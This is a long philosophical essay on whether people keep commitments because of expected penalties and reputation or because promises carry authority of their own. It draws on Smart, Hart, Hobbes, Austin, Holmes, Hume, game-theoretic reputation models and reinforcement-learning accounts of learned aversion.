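# Why commitments move us: anticipated consequences or intrinsic authority

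## What the question asks

A commitment settles in advance what a person is to do. Promises are the familiar kind, but commitments also include a resolution to stop smoking, a private rule such as never drinking on weekdays, and a rule of a club or country that someone accepts. People often act on their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them, and philosophers, lawyers, economists and psychologists disagree about why. One family of accounts holds that commitments move people through the consequences they expect, such as a penalty, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The other holds that having promised, or being under a rule, is a reason in its own right, and that a person can act on it without considering the consequences. The two are hardest to reconcile when breaking a commitment seems to have very few consequences.

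Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will spend a certain sum of his own money on the friend's neglected garden. The friend dies soon afterwards, and nobody else knows about the promise. The money would improve the garden, but it would do somewhat more good at a local clinic. Should he spend it on the garden, and will he?

The case is based on one in Smart (1956), *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, in which a man on a desert island promises his dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Once home, he thinks of a hospital that could do more with it. Because the fortune was the friend's, Smart's version also raises the question of whether one may redirect another person's estate. When the money is the promisor's own, only the promise (and perhaps the friendship) ties it to the garden. The word "somewhat" also matters, because if the clinic needed the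 money this week to save a child, hardly anyone would insist on giving it to the garden, and we would learn very little from the case.

### Moving and binding

"Will he?" is a psychological question about the promise's motivational force, which is its power to get him to act on it. "Should he?" is a question of justification about its normative force, which is its power to make it true that he ought to act on it.

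In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses a robbery to distinguish being obliged from having an obligation. A gunman threatens to shoot someone unless he hands over his money, and the victim pays. We would naturally say that the victim "was obliged" to pay, but it would be quite wrong to say that he "had an obligation" to. "Was obliged" is mainly about his beliefs and motives: he expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. Had the gunman threatened only to pinch him, even "was obliged" would sound odd. An obligation doesn't depend on such beliefs or motives. A man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he is sure that he will never be caught, and he has it whether or not he goes.

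Hart's example of the reverse is a hardened swindler who makes off without paying his rent and feels no pressure to pay. A tenancy agreement includes a promise to pay, so the swindler's promise binds him but does not move him.

Smart gives a more personal example. He thinks it would be most rational to give the island money to the hospital, but admits he is pretty sure he would keep the promise himself, out of moral habit. In his view, the promise would move him without binding him. Even if Smart is wrong about what the man ought to do, what he says about himself is coherent.

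A commitment's normative force is a pull on what one ought to do. Other considerations may overcome that pull, but the commitment still binds. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, follows Hart in holding that a person can have an obligation to someone and yet see that he ought not to fulfill it, perhaps because of the suffering it would cause. A commitment can also bind when little is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* gives the example of an obligation not to walk on someone else's lawn without consent, though the reason not to is trivial. The garden promise might likewise create a genuine obligation, though a slight one.

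### Who can let the agent off

Commitments differ in who has a right to have them kept and who can waive that right. A promisor owes it to the promisee to keep the promise, and the promisee can release him or hold him to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts this duty with the duty not to harm, which everyone owes to everyone.

A resolution is an intention someone forms to withstand inclinations he expects to have later. Nobody else has a claim on it, and the person who made it can apparently drop it whenever he likes. Thomas Hobbes concluded that people cannot bind themselves, since "he that can bind, can release". Some recent philosophers deny that the power to bind always comes with the power to release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Alida Liberman's view that certain vows to oneself are irrevocable.

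A personal rule is a standing resolution that covers a series of similar choices. The person who made the rule can also release himself from it, but it can be unclear whether he has done so. Someone who resolved not to drink on weekdays and then drinks on a Tuesday may have abandoned the rule or made a single exception to it, and often he could not say which.

Under an accepted social rule, a group usually holds the claim. Hart describes the traditional picture of obligation as a chain binding a person. The group or its officials may hold the other end and insist on performance, as in criminal law, or the group may leave it to a private individual who can choose whether to insist, as in civil law. The person under the rule can stop accepting it but cannot repeal it alone.

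The garden promise fits this scheme awkwardly, because the only person who could have released the man is dead. Perhaps he now has a commitment that nobody can lift, or perhaps his friend's claim on him ended when the friend died. Promises to the dead are a persistent problem for several theories of how promises bind, since on most views the dead can no longer be disappointed. The man might tell himself that his friend would have released him had he known about the clinic. He may well be right, but that is not the same as his friend having released him.

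### What could follow from a breach

An anticipated consequence is anything the agent expects to result from keeping or breaking the commitment, including his own later feelings and conduct. A consequence helps explain his choice only through his expectation of it, so guilt he feels a year later has no bearing on why he chose as he did unless he expected it.

Some consequences are external sanctions, penalties that other people impose for the breach. These can be informal. The social pressure that Hart finds behind rules of obligation ranges from physical punishment to verbal disapproval. A breach can also damage the man's reputation without anyone punishing him, because people who learn of it expect less of him and make fewer arrangements with him. A secret breach has neither consequence unless an accident exposes it, as in Smart's example of a note that washes ashore in a bottle.

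Guilt and shame are internal sanctions, and neither they nor effects on the agent's own later conduct require a witness. Smart concedes that breaking the island promise would slightly weaken the survivor's character as a habitual promise keeper, and he adds the strain of lying whenever anyone asks what the dying man wanted. The last kind of consequence is the effect on other people. Breaking the promise benefits the clinic's patients. If nobody finds out, it does not damage the general faith in promises, which Smart thinks will normally decide the matter for a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by their results).

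So secrecy removes many of the consequences but leaves guilt and the damage to the man's own habits. Anyone who wants to explain his planting the garden by its consequences will probably appeal to one of these. Appealing to guilt is difficult, though, because people mostly feel guilty about what they already believe is wrong. If the man expects guilt because he believes he would be wronging his friend, then the expected guilt depends on a prior belief that the promise binds, even if guilt is what gets him to the garden center. A trained discomfort wouldn't depend on such a belief, though the two might feel much the same to him.

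### Reasons that come from the promise itself

A commitment has intrinsic authority if it is itself a reason to act, whatever the agent expects to follow from keeping it. This idea is hard to define and is usually explained through content-independence. Ordinary reasons come from an act's merits, such as the health benefits of exercise, while a content-independent reason comes from the fact that someone promised or required the act. Hart introduced the notion for commands. *On Content-Independent Reasons* (Sciaraffa 2008) quotes his observation that a commander may issue many orders that have nothing in common and still intend each of them to be a reason for doing what it orders.

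Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* gives a testable definition of content-independent reasons. Such a reason involves something that has a content, such as a command or a promise, and changing that content alters neither whether the agent has the reason nor how much it weighs. It changes only which act the reason favors. Suppose a parent orders a child to go to bed, the child asks why, and the parent answers, "Because I told you to." If the order were "Eat your peas" instead, the child would have an equally weighty reason to do that. If a stranger gave the original order, the child would not have this reason.

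The garden promise seems to pass. If the friend had asked for equally demanding repairs to the village bandstand instead, the man would have had the same reason to do those. If the friend had only remarked that the garden looked sad, the man would have made no promise and had no such reason.

The claim about weight is open to doubt, because a promise to collect someone's child from school seems to matter more than a promise to meet for lunch. Adams could reply that the child's welfare is an additional reason to keep the first promise, since he allows that a person can have several reasons for one act. Owens, however, thinks that when an obligation weighs heavily, it does so because of the interests it protects, and that this is true of promises too. If he is right, the bare fact of having promised may not weigh much when the promise concerns something as minor as a flower bed.

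Content-independence is also too broad a test for intrinsic authority. Adams describes a woman who runs an investment fund and whose son, an employee, advises her to buy a stock. She knows the advice is bad but buys the stock anyway to soothe their difficult relationship. Her reason is content-independent, since she would have had it whatever stock he named, but it rests entirely on a result she hopes for. The same is true of a merchant who keeps every promise, wise or foolish, to protect his reputation. Intrinsic authority therefore requires both that the reason stay the same when the content changes and that it not rest on what the agent expects to gain or avoid.

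There is also a limit at the other end, since hardly anyone thinks a promise to commit murder is binding. Adams holds that anyone who orders an egregious injustice forfeits the authority to give orders at all, but he suspects that promises need a different solution. The garden case is nowhere near this limit.

A commitment's intrinsic authority is different from what psychologists call intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for its own sake, for instance out of enjoyment. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, a chapter of the book *Can the Public Be Trusted?*, notes that legal writers also apply the term "intrinsic motivation" to morality and legitimacy, which may fall outside the strict definition because they do not concern the activity itself. If the man with the promise hates gardening but plants the borders simply because he said he would, he acts on the promise's intrinsic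 authority without being intrinsically motivated in the psychologists' sense.

### Two questions, four combinations

What makes the promise binding and what moves the man are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Suppose he plants the garden and is right to do so.

| | Expected consequences move him | The promise itself moves him |
|---|---|---|
| **The promise binds because of results** | His habit of keeping his word does more good than the gift to the clinic would, and he plants in order to protect the habit. | The habit does more good than the gift would, but he never thinks of that. He plants because he promised. |
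| **The promise binds in itself** | Having promised is enough to bind him, but he plants because he dreads the guilt. | Having promised is enough to bind him, and he plants because he promised. |

Both mixed cells are consistent. Smart's example of a man who sees someone drowning and dives in illustrates the one at the top right. The man has no time to reason about results and does not try, but on Smart's view results justify trusting such instincts, because people who have them do more good than people who stop to calculate. The same reasoning applies when people are tempted to bias the calculation in their own favor. An unhappily married man who tries to calculate whether divorce would be for the best will probably exaggerate his own misery and underrate the harm to his children, so he may get better results by following the common rule.

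The bottom-left cell is, if anything, more ordinary. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens reserves the word "obey" for people whom the obligation itself moves to comply. Owens notes that others do what a binding command requires for different reasons, for example because they know that everyone else will. Their lack of respect for the authority does not make the command any less binding. Lewis makes a related point about justification and motive in a law-review article on why people ought to obey laws. A person can sincerely say that laws deserve obedience because they keep life from becoming nasty and brutish, and add that his own reason for obeying is to stay out of trouble.

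The rows and columns call for different kinds of evidence. The rows require philosophical argument, because no experiment on why people keep promises could show that promises bind. Philosophers dispute whether the binding comes from a social practice, from the expectations a promise raises, or from a power to bind oneself. They also dispute whether a promise only adds weight to one side or, as Joseph Raz holds, also excludes some competing reasons from consideration. The columns are an empirical matter, but people often comply for several reasons at once, as *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* stresses, and it is hard to tell which dominates. A passer-by who saw the finished garden could not tell which cell the man belonged in, and the man himself might not know.

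Consistency is also a fairly weak requirement. The man at the top right is comfortable as long as he does not ask why he should keep promises. Suppose he asks, concludes that only the results matter, and works out that the clinic would do more good this time. Smart compares someone who still follows the rule to a sailor whose almanac is right 99% of the time. The sailor calculates his true position, finds that the almanac disagrees, and steers by the almanac anyway. Smart calls this superstition, though he allows that a navigator prone to slips may do better with the almanac, and a moral reasoner prone to bias may do better with the rule. It is unclear how far this gives the man with the garden a reason to follow the rule. He parts with the same sum either way, so he has little to gain by fooling himself, unless he would enjoy the clinic's thanks.

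## Penalties, reputation and self-interest

The simplest explanation of why people keep their word is that breaking it would leave them worse off. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan* (1651), his treatise on political authority. Chapter 14 defines a covenant as a contract in which one party delivers now and trusts the other to perform later. Hobbes doubts that words alone hold the second party to it, since "nothing is more easily broken then a mans word." He thinks people keep covenants because they fear some bad consequence of breaking them.

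Hobbes allows for one motive other than fear for keeping a promise, a pride in appearing not to need to break it. He thinks this pride is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure, who in his view are most people. So he concludes that a stranger can safely rely only on fear.

Hobbes thinks people commonly fear each other more than they fear God. Outside a state, however, there is no common power to fear, so whoever performs his side of a covenant first puts himself at his enemy's mercy. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes concludes that covenants of mutual trust become valid only once some power can punish a breach severely enough to outweigh its benefit.

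### The Foole

Hobbes then considers an objection from an opponent he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called "injustice". But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the prize, such as a kingdom, would put a man beyond the power of everyone he has cheated.

Hobbes first limits the Foole's question to cases where the other party has already performed or a state can enforce the bargain, because otherwise there is no valid covenant to break. He then argues that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a lucky escape doesn't make a reckless breach reasonable. In a condition of war nobody can survive without allies, and a man who breaks faith with his allies declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. After that, a group would admit him or keep him only by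 mistake, and he can't reasonably stake his safety on other people's mistakes. A rebel can't reasonably expect to win the kingdom either, and if he does win it, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

Much of this depends on the word "declares," because someone who breaks an agreement in secret declares nothing. Hobbes could answer that nobody is certain of secrecy, and that a small chance of exposure is enough to deter a breach when exposure means death. Suppose a man would lose 10,000 units of welfare if he were expelled, and a breach carries a one in a thousand chance of expulsion. His expected loss is 10, so he would be foolish to risk it for a gain of 4. But people in a settled society who cheat a business partner seldom risk their lives, and some can be fairly confident of getting away with it.

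The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contemporary scholars find Hobbes's reply to the Foole unsatisfying, because it doesn't rule out cases where breaking a covenant has the higher expected benefit. Gregory Kavka and Kinch Hoekstra have tried to rehabilitate the reply. According to *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, very little separates the Foole's views from Hobbes's own, because the Foole uses Hobbes's principle of self-interest. They disagree mainly about how likely a breach is to benefit the person who commits it.

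### Commands, courts and the bad man

The English jurist John Austin built the penalty into the definition of duty in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He argued that a person issues a command when he expresses a wish and has both the power and the purpose to harm whoever disregards it. Austin called this harm the sanction, and held that anyone liable to it has a duty to comply. Tone doesn't matter on this account, so even a courteous request is a command if the speaker is able and willing to punish refusal. Austin didn't count rewards as sanctions, because an offer of payment may persuade someone to perform a service but doesn't oblige him to.

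For Austin, the smallest chance of the smallest evil is enough to create a duty, and a larger or likelier evil only makes obedience more probable. A one-dollar fine that officials collect from one offender in a thousand would therefore create a duty, although a breach costs a tenth of a cent on average. Pomona College's *Philosophy 34*, a set of course notes, treats weak sanctions as a problem internal to Austin's theory, since some laws carry penalties that clearly do not regularly motivate people. If the sanction is meant to explain why duties motivate us, a sanction that nobody minds explains very little. Austin's theory is about what binds people, and it explains what moves them only when the penalty is large enough for them to notice.

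The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes shifted attention from the ruler's commands to the court's decisions. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he advises anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbors' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he wants to know what the courts will do. To him, a legal duty is only a prediction that he will suffer in some way if he does or omits certain things, and a fine is no different from a tax of the same amount.

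Holmes thinks contracts show this most clearly, because at common law the duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you don't. Suppose a farmer has agreed to sell his grain for 100, and another buyer then offers 130. If a court would award the first buyer 20, a bad man would sell to the second, pay the 20 and be 10 better off. Holmes finds support in the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke, who held that a man who covenants to grant a lease intends to keep a choice between granting it and paying damages. Holmes admits exceptions, because courts sometimes order a person to perform and imprison him if he refuses.

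Holmes asks his audience to imagine themselves indifferent to "other and greater things" only while they study law, and he says that a good man finds his reasons in conscience. His account is therefore not a theory of why most people keep their promises. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that later generations have read their own theories into the lecture, and that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. The bad man is still a useful figure because, for him, a promise has no force beyond its penalties.

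### What trust is worth

Hobbes, Austin and Holmes all rely on somebody with the power to punish, but David Hume does not. In *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he imagines two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting the two fields together. But the farmer with the later crop would have to help first, and he knows that his neighbor doesn't care about him and will have no reason to return the favor. He stays at home, his neighbor does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests because they can't trust each other.

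Hume thinks people invented promises to solve this problem. When someone promises, he expresses a resolution and also "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. The penalty gives him a new motive, whereas expressing a resolution would only report one he already had. People soon learn from experience how much they gain from being trusted, so interest is "the first obligation to the performance of promises." Public interest, education and the efforts of politicians later produce a moral feeling, which gives people a second obligation.

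Whether Hume's penalty, the loss of trust, makes it in a promisor's interest to keep his word depends on how much he values later benefits. Suppose that keeping a promise means giving up a benefit of 4 today, and that the trust he retains is worth 2 to him in every later period. He values a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ (his discount factor) of the same benefit today, a benefit in the period after that at δ², and so on. Continued trust is then worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise serves his interest at least as well as breaking it if that total is at least 4, so δ must be at least 2/3.

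The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will end. If a perfectly patient man thinks there is a one-in-three chance each period that he and his partner will part, he is exactly at the threshold. If he were also slightly impatient, he would do better to break his word.

Secrecy raises the threshold. If others notice a breach only half the time, he loses on average only half the value of future trust. The full value, δ/(1 − δ), must then be at least 4 for keeping the commitment to be in his interest, so δ must be at least 0.8. In general, if keeping it means giving up *c*, trust is worth *b* per period and others notice a breach with probability *p*, keeping it is in his interest only when δ is at least *c*/(*c* + *pb*).

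| Cost of keeping | Value of trust per period | Chance that others notice a breach | Lowest discount factor at which keeping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/10 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | none below 1 |

The fourth row is a smaller version of the Foole's case, in which the gain from breaking a promise is a kingdom. Making the temptation ten times larger has the same effect as making detection ten times less likely, so reputation protects minor promises better than major ones. The calculation also reads Hume's "never" literally, so that someone who breaks a promise is never trusted again. If people forgave a breach after two periods, the promisor would lose at most 4, and keeping the promise would be worthwhile only for someone with no impatience and no doubt about the future.

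Self-interest gives people even less reason to keep promises when they know when their dealings will end. Suppose two people know they will deal with each other exactly ten times. In the tenth dealing, the promisor has no later trust to protect, so he saves 4 by breaking his word. His partner can work this out and won't trust him in that dealing. The promisor then gains nothing by keeping his word in the ninth, so he will break it then too, and his partner can also work that out. The same reasoning applies to each earlier dealing, back to the first.

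The argument assumes that both parties know the end date and know each other to be purely self-interested. If the partner suspects the promisor may simply be honest, the promisor may have reason to protect that impression for a while. But near the end, he would cheat even a partner who trusted him blindly. At a discount factor of 0.9, the last two periods of trust are worth only 3.42 to him, less than the 4 he saves by breaking his word.

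In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational to be disposed to keep promises even when breaking them would be to one's advantage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people with this disposition can make agreements that people who calculate their advantage case by case cannot, because others have reason to trust them. This helps only if others can recognize the disposition. It also leaves open what moves the promisor to perform once his partner has done his part and he would gain by walking away. If his disposition holds him to the bargain, expected gain may explain why he acquired it, but not what moves him now.

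### When nobody can find out

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells a story about a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave the same way, because people act justly only because they lack the power to get away with injustice.

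With the ring, the chance of detection is zero, as in the last row of the table. Hobbes's reply to the Foole also fails here. Hobbes says that a man can't count on other people's errors, but the shepherd can, because he causes them. Anyone who thinks that only penalties and reputation move people therefore has to agree with Glaucon about what the just man would do. But Glaucon's claim is a prediction about human behavior, and the story isn't evidence for it.

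*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* objects to Hume with the case of a traveler who passes through a remote town, cons the locals out of their cash, promises to pay them back, and disappears. The whole town will find out that he broke his promise, but he doesn't care, because he will never need their trust again. This is a good objection to Hume's account of interest as an account of what binds the traveler, since he surely ought to repay the money. It is a much weaker objection about motives, because the traveler behaves exactly as we'd expect of someone moved only by self-interest.

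The garden promise is different because the man who made it is not a swindler. Hobbes might not think he owes the garden, since in *Leviathan* a bare promise of a future gift does not bind the promisor unless some other sign shows that he meant to part with his right. Because the promise is secret and the cost is the same either way, he risks no penalty or loss of reputation by breaking it, and self-interest gives him no reason to break it. On the simplest account he should be indifferent, and even a faint concern for the clinic's patients should be enough to make him favor the clinic. If he plants the garden anyway, something other than these motives moved him.

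Religious belief could supply a penalty. Hobbes says that an oath invites God's vengeance on the swearer if he breaks it, and the Foole who denies justice also denies in his heart that God exists. To someone who believes that God sees and punishes every breach, no promise is secret, and the shepherd's ring of invisibility would be useless. His motive for keeping his word would still be fear of a penalty, as Hobbes understood.

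### Hart's objections

The ring and the garden test a claim about what moves people, whereas Hart's main target was the claim that penalties explain what an obligation is. By Austin's definition, the gunman in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* issues a command, because he expresses a wish and is able and willing to harm his victim. The victim would then have a duty to pay, but in Hart's view he was only obliged to. Turning the gunman into a ruler who gives general orders and whom people habitually obey doesn't solve the problem. The coercion is larger and more regular, but orders, threats and habits still don't make a rule.

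Even if we ignore the victim's fears, we can't define an obligation by the actual chance of punishment. Suppose Hart's conscript has fled the country or bribed the court, so that he has no chance of being punished. We can still say without contradiction that he had an obligation to report, which we couldn't do if having an obligation simply meant being likely to suffer. Austin's definition allows for tiny chances of punishment, but here the chance is zero.

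Hart concedes that obligation and the risk of punishment usually go together, and that there might be little point in talking about people's legal obligations if they weren't generally enforced. He compares this to cricket, where someone who says that a batsman is out takes it for granted that the players, umpire and scorer will respond as they normally do, but isn't predicting it.

His more fundamental objection is that a breach of a rule is a reason for punishing someone and not merely a sign that punishment is coming. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a tenant had a legal duty to repair a roof. If the question is really what the court will do, she has to predict her own ruling, which she can't do because her ruling depends on how she answers the question. A trial judge could at least try to predict what an appeal court would say, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court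 to predict. They have to treat the rule as a reason for their decision.

Holmes has a partial answer, because he was describing the work of lawyers, who are paid to tell clients what courts will do, and a prediction may be all that matters to a client. But if the theory applies only to legal advice, it doesn't explain what a judge is doing when she makes the ruling the lawyer tries to predict.

Hart's own account rests on a distinction between the external and the internal point of view. From the external point of view, an observer can record that people in a group behave in a certain way and that anyone who deviates meets hostility. From the internal point of view, a member who accepts the rule uses it to guide his own conduct. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), warns against taking "internal" to mean "belonging to an insider." The bad man is an insider too, because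 he lives under the law and has to decide what to do about it, but he does not accept its rules. Someone who accepts a rule intends to follow it, criticizes people who break it, regards such criticism as legitimate, and uses words such as "ought" and "wrong." A man who accepts the rule that men bare their heads in church may say that it was wrong of him to keep his hat on last Sunday, even if nobody saw him.

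If a friend promises to meet us and doesn't come, we consider him less reliable, as we would a bus that often failed to arrive. We also hold his absence against him, which makes sense only if he ought to have come. Hume's penalty for breaking a promise, the loss of others' trust, explains why we consider him less reliable but not why we hold his absence against him.

### What keeps the rule alive

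A defender of the self-interest account can agree that people speak and reason from the internal point of view, and then ask what keeps them doing it. Hart describes how people who accept rules behave and talk, but leaves open why they accept them. In a passage that Shapiro quotes, Hart lists "calculations of long-term self-interest" among the reasons people may have for accepting a legal system, along with concern for others, tradition and the wish to do as others do. Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to collect their paychecks. By the same reasoning, a merchant could accept a rule of keeping promises, criticize those who break it, and reproach himself for his own lapses, all because merchants with that attitude prosper.

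The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer also questions whether Hart's focus on people who accept rules survives if most people turn out to resemble the bad man. *Hart and the Concepts of Law*, a reply to Schauer, points out that Hart chose to write about issues he considered conceptual rather than empirical. That is a fair defense, but it also means that his analysis of obligation is not evidence that obligations, rather than penalties, usually move people.

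The two camps have long coexisted. *Seeing Tort Law from the Internal Point of View* (2006) observes that legal philosophers widely credit Hart with demolishing the view that a duty is a prediction of sanctions, while thinking inspired by Holmes still dominates academic work on torts, the law of civil wrongs. Both can persist because a scholar predicting how a liability rule will change drivers' behavior may do quite well by assuming that drivers care only about sanctions, like Holmes's "bad man", even if that assumption would make a poor definition of a driver's duty.

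It would be harder to suppose that everyone, including judges, is a bad man. Hart held that a legal system can exist only if at least its officials accept its rules. If judges enforced the law purely from fear, someone would have to threaten them, and someone else would have to threaten that person. The self-interest theorist might reply that officials can discipline each other, since each depends on the others for salary and standing. That seems possible, but they would still need a common standard for deciding when a judge had misbehaved and for criticizing him. Using a standard in this way is most of what Hart means by accepting a rule.

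The merchant's motives show most clearly on the last day before he retires, when he could break a promise without suffering for it. If he weighs the gains and losses and breaks it, he was a bad man all along who had learned to talk like a good one. If he keeps it without weighing them, self-interest explains why he adopted the rule of keeping promises years ago, but he kept this promise because of the rule.

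Hume's two stages fit the second merchant well, because the moral feeling that followed interest can still motivate him when the interest has gone. They may also fit the man with the garden. He has nothing to gain from this promise, but he may have gained all his life from keeping promises, and his parents may have taught him to be ashamed of breaking them. If he plants the borders to avoid that shame, he is acting to avoid a penalty, even though nobody else is there to impose it.

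## Learned rewards and learned aversions

The man with the garden might keep his promise because of his upbringing, without expecting to feel ashamed if he broke it. The thought of breaking his word could be unpleasant to him, like the smell of a food that once made him ill, and he could reject it without considering the consequences. His motive would then be a learned value, the worth he has come to attach to an act through past reward and punishment. Learned values can outlast the conditions that produced them, so they might explain why a rule moves someone who faces no penalty, without assuming that the rule has any authority.

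### Instructions and experience

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *An Operant Analysis of Problem Solving* (1966), distinguished behavior shaped directly by its consequences from behavior that follows a rule. In one of his examples, a blacksmith teaches his apprentice a rhyme about how to work the bellows, so that the apprentice doesn't have to find the right stroke by trial and error. Skinner thought that people follow rules, advice and instructions because doing so has generally had good results for them before. An apprentice who has often benefited from following instructions may therefore follow a new one before he has experienced its results.

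Robert Zettle and Steven Hayes (1982) later divided rule-following by the consequences that sustain it. Pliance is following a rule because others reward obedience, and tracking is following it because it describes the world correctly. An apprentice who uses the rhyme to please the smith is pliant, while one who uses it because it makes the fire hotter is tracking. Both work the bellows the same way as long as the smith is watching and the rhyme is accurate. If the smith buys new bellows that need a different stroke but still insists on the rhyme, only the pliant apprentice has a reason to keep using it.

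However, a tracker has to notice that the world has changed. Mark Galizio (1979) found that people in his experiments kept following inaccurate instructions while doing so cost them nothing, and stopped when it lost them money.

Neither term quite fits the garden promise. Nobody is left to approve of the man for planting it. The advice that breaking promises loses other people's trust is generally sound, but it is false for a promise nobody knows about. If approval or good advice taught him to keep promises, the lesson has carried over to a case where it no longer holds.

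### What a penalty leaves behind

A formula from the study of reinforcement learning shows how a lesson can survive the conditions that taught it:

V ← V + α(r − V)

An agent attaches a value V to breaking a rule, then receives a penalty r for doing so. It moves V toward r by a fraction α of the difference between them, called the learning rate. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) gives the example of an agent that values an action at 1.3, receives a reward of 2.0 and raises the value to 1.5. The agent doesn't have to remember each past result, because V is a running average that gives recent results more weight.

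Suppose α is 0.2, V starts at 0, and each breach brings a gain of 5 and a penalty of −10. The agent knows the gain in advance, so V tracks only the penalty, and the agent breaks the rule whenever 5 + V is above zero. The first breach lowers V from 0 to 0.2 × (−10), or −2.

| Punished breaches so far | Learned value of a breach (V) | Gain plus learned value | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
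| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | Breaks the rule |
| 1 | −2.00 | 3.00 | Breaks the rule |
| 2 | −3.60 | 1.40 | Breaks the rule |
| 3 | −4.88 | 0.12 | Breaks the rule |
| 4 | −5.90 | −0.90 | Keeps the rule |

Each breach left the agent 5 worse off on balance, but the aversion took four breaches to outweigh the gain. Suppose the authorities then abolish the penalty. V changes only when the agent breaks the rule, which it no longer does, so V stays at −5.90 and the agent never finds out that it could break the rule without being punished.

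By contrast, an agent that plans from a model of the world can change its behavior as soon as it is told that the penalty has changed. If it is told about the penalty at the start, it works out that a breach would leave it 5 worse off on balance, and it keeps the rule. When it is told about the abolition, it works out that a breach would now leave it 5 better off, and it breaks the rule at the next opportunity. Holmes's bad man, who wants to know what the courts will do, is such a planner. An observer who arrived after the abolition could easily think that the agent that learned from experience was keeping the rule on principle.

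The observer could discover the mistake by offering the agent a gain of 6. The agent would then break the rule, because its aversion is worth only 5.90. A single accidental breach would also undo its restraint if it went unpunished, because V would rise to −4.72 and the gain of 5 would again outweigh the aversion. Further unpunished breaches would weaken the aversion more. Restraint lasts longer after harsher training. One penalty of −50 would take V straight to −10, and V would then rise above −5 only after four unpunished breaches.

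Experience can also make an agent more cautious than the penalty justifies. If the authorities catch two in five breaches, the average penalty is 4, so breaking the rule brings a net gain on average. But once V has settled near −4, a single penalty lowers it to −5.2, and the agent never breaks the rule again.

Whether a learned aversion extends to secret promises depends on which situations the agent tells apart. Cushman points out that people attach a value to an act in a context, since swinging a hammer at a nail is fine and swinging it at someone's shin is not. Similarly, a child whose parents punish only the broken promises they discover could learn to dislike breaking promises only when someone might find out, and so have no aversion to breaking a secret one. Past penalties therefore explain the planted garden only if the man never learned to treat secret promises differently, or if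 something made breaking them unpleasant too.

### Guilt without a witness

Guilt may make broken commitments unpleasant. The psychologist Hans Eysenck called conscience a conditioned reflex. On this view, a child breaks a promise, a parent gets angry, and the anger upsets the child. After enough repetitions, breaking a promise upsets the child even if his parents never find out. The original penalties needn't be severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* includes disapproving body language and gossip among the ways people enforce norms.

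Cushman describes a related theory by James Blair and colleagues, in which most children find other people's distress unpleasant and so develop an aversion to acts that usually cause it, such as hitting, insulting and deceiving. Consistent with the theory, psychopaths don't react to distress in the ordinary way and have trouble learning to avoid acts with unpleasant results. A child could learn to dislike breaking promises by seeing a friend's disappointed face, without being scolded.

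Guilt would also make a learned aversion more durable. If the agent in the table felt guilt worth −6 after every breach, an accidental breach after the abolition would leave V at about −5.92 instead of weakening it. Conditioned reactions usually fade without reinforcement, so the guilt should decline over a long run of unpunished breaches. But someone who always keeps his promises never has such a run, so his guilt can't fade in this way.

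### Habit and planning

Researchers call learning like that in the table model-free, because the agent has no model of what leads to what. A model-based agent has such a model and uses it to plan. An experiment with rats distinguishes the two. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then put it straight back in the apparatus. A rat that planned would leave the lever alone, since it no longer wants the food. Rats press it anyway under some conditions but behave more like planners under others, so Cushman concludes that rats, like humans, can choose in both ways.

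Recordings from monkeys suggest how an act could acquire a value of its own. Some dopamine neurons at first fired when the monkeys received juice. Once a visual cue reliably predicted the juice, the neurons fired in response to the cue instead. Value can move backward like this through several steps, so that an early step becomes attractive even though the reward is still far off.

Cushman uses the distinction to replace moral psychology's familiar contrast between emotion and reason. One system values actions directly and underlies thoughts such as "I must tell George the truth because lying is wrong." The other values outcomes and underlies the thought that deceiving George will eventually hurt him. Cushman applies this to a well-known puzzle in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but few would push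 a man in front of it to stop it. According to Cushman, this is because pushing people has usually turned out badly, on the playground and in films, whereas flipping switches has not.

Some of his evidence comes from pretend harm. Volunteers fired a fake gun at a person or hit a plastic baby doll against a table, and their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion. The effect was weaker when they watched someone else do the same, and when they made similar but harmless movements. They knew they would hurt nobody, and if they had merely been imagining an injury, watching should have affected them just as much, so performing the act itself seems to have bothered them.

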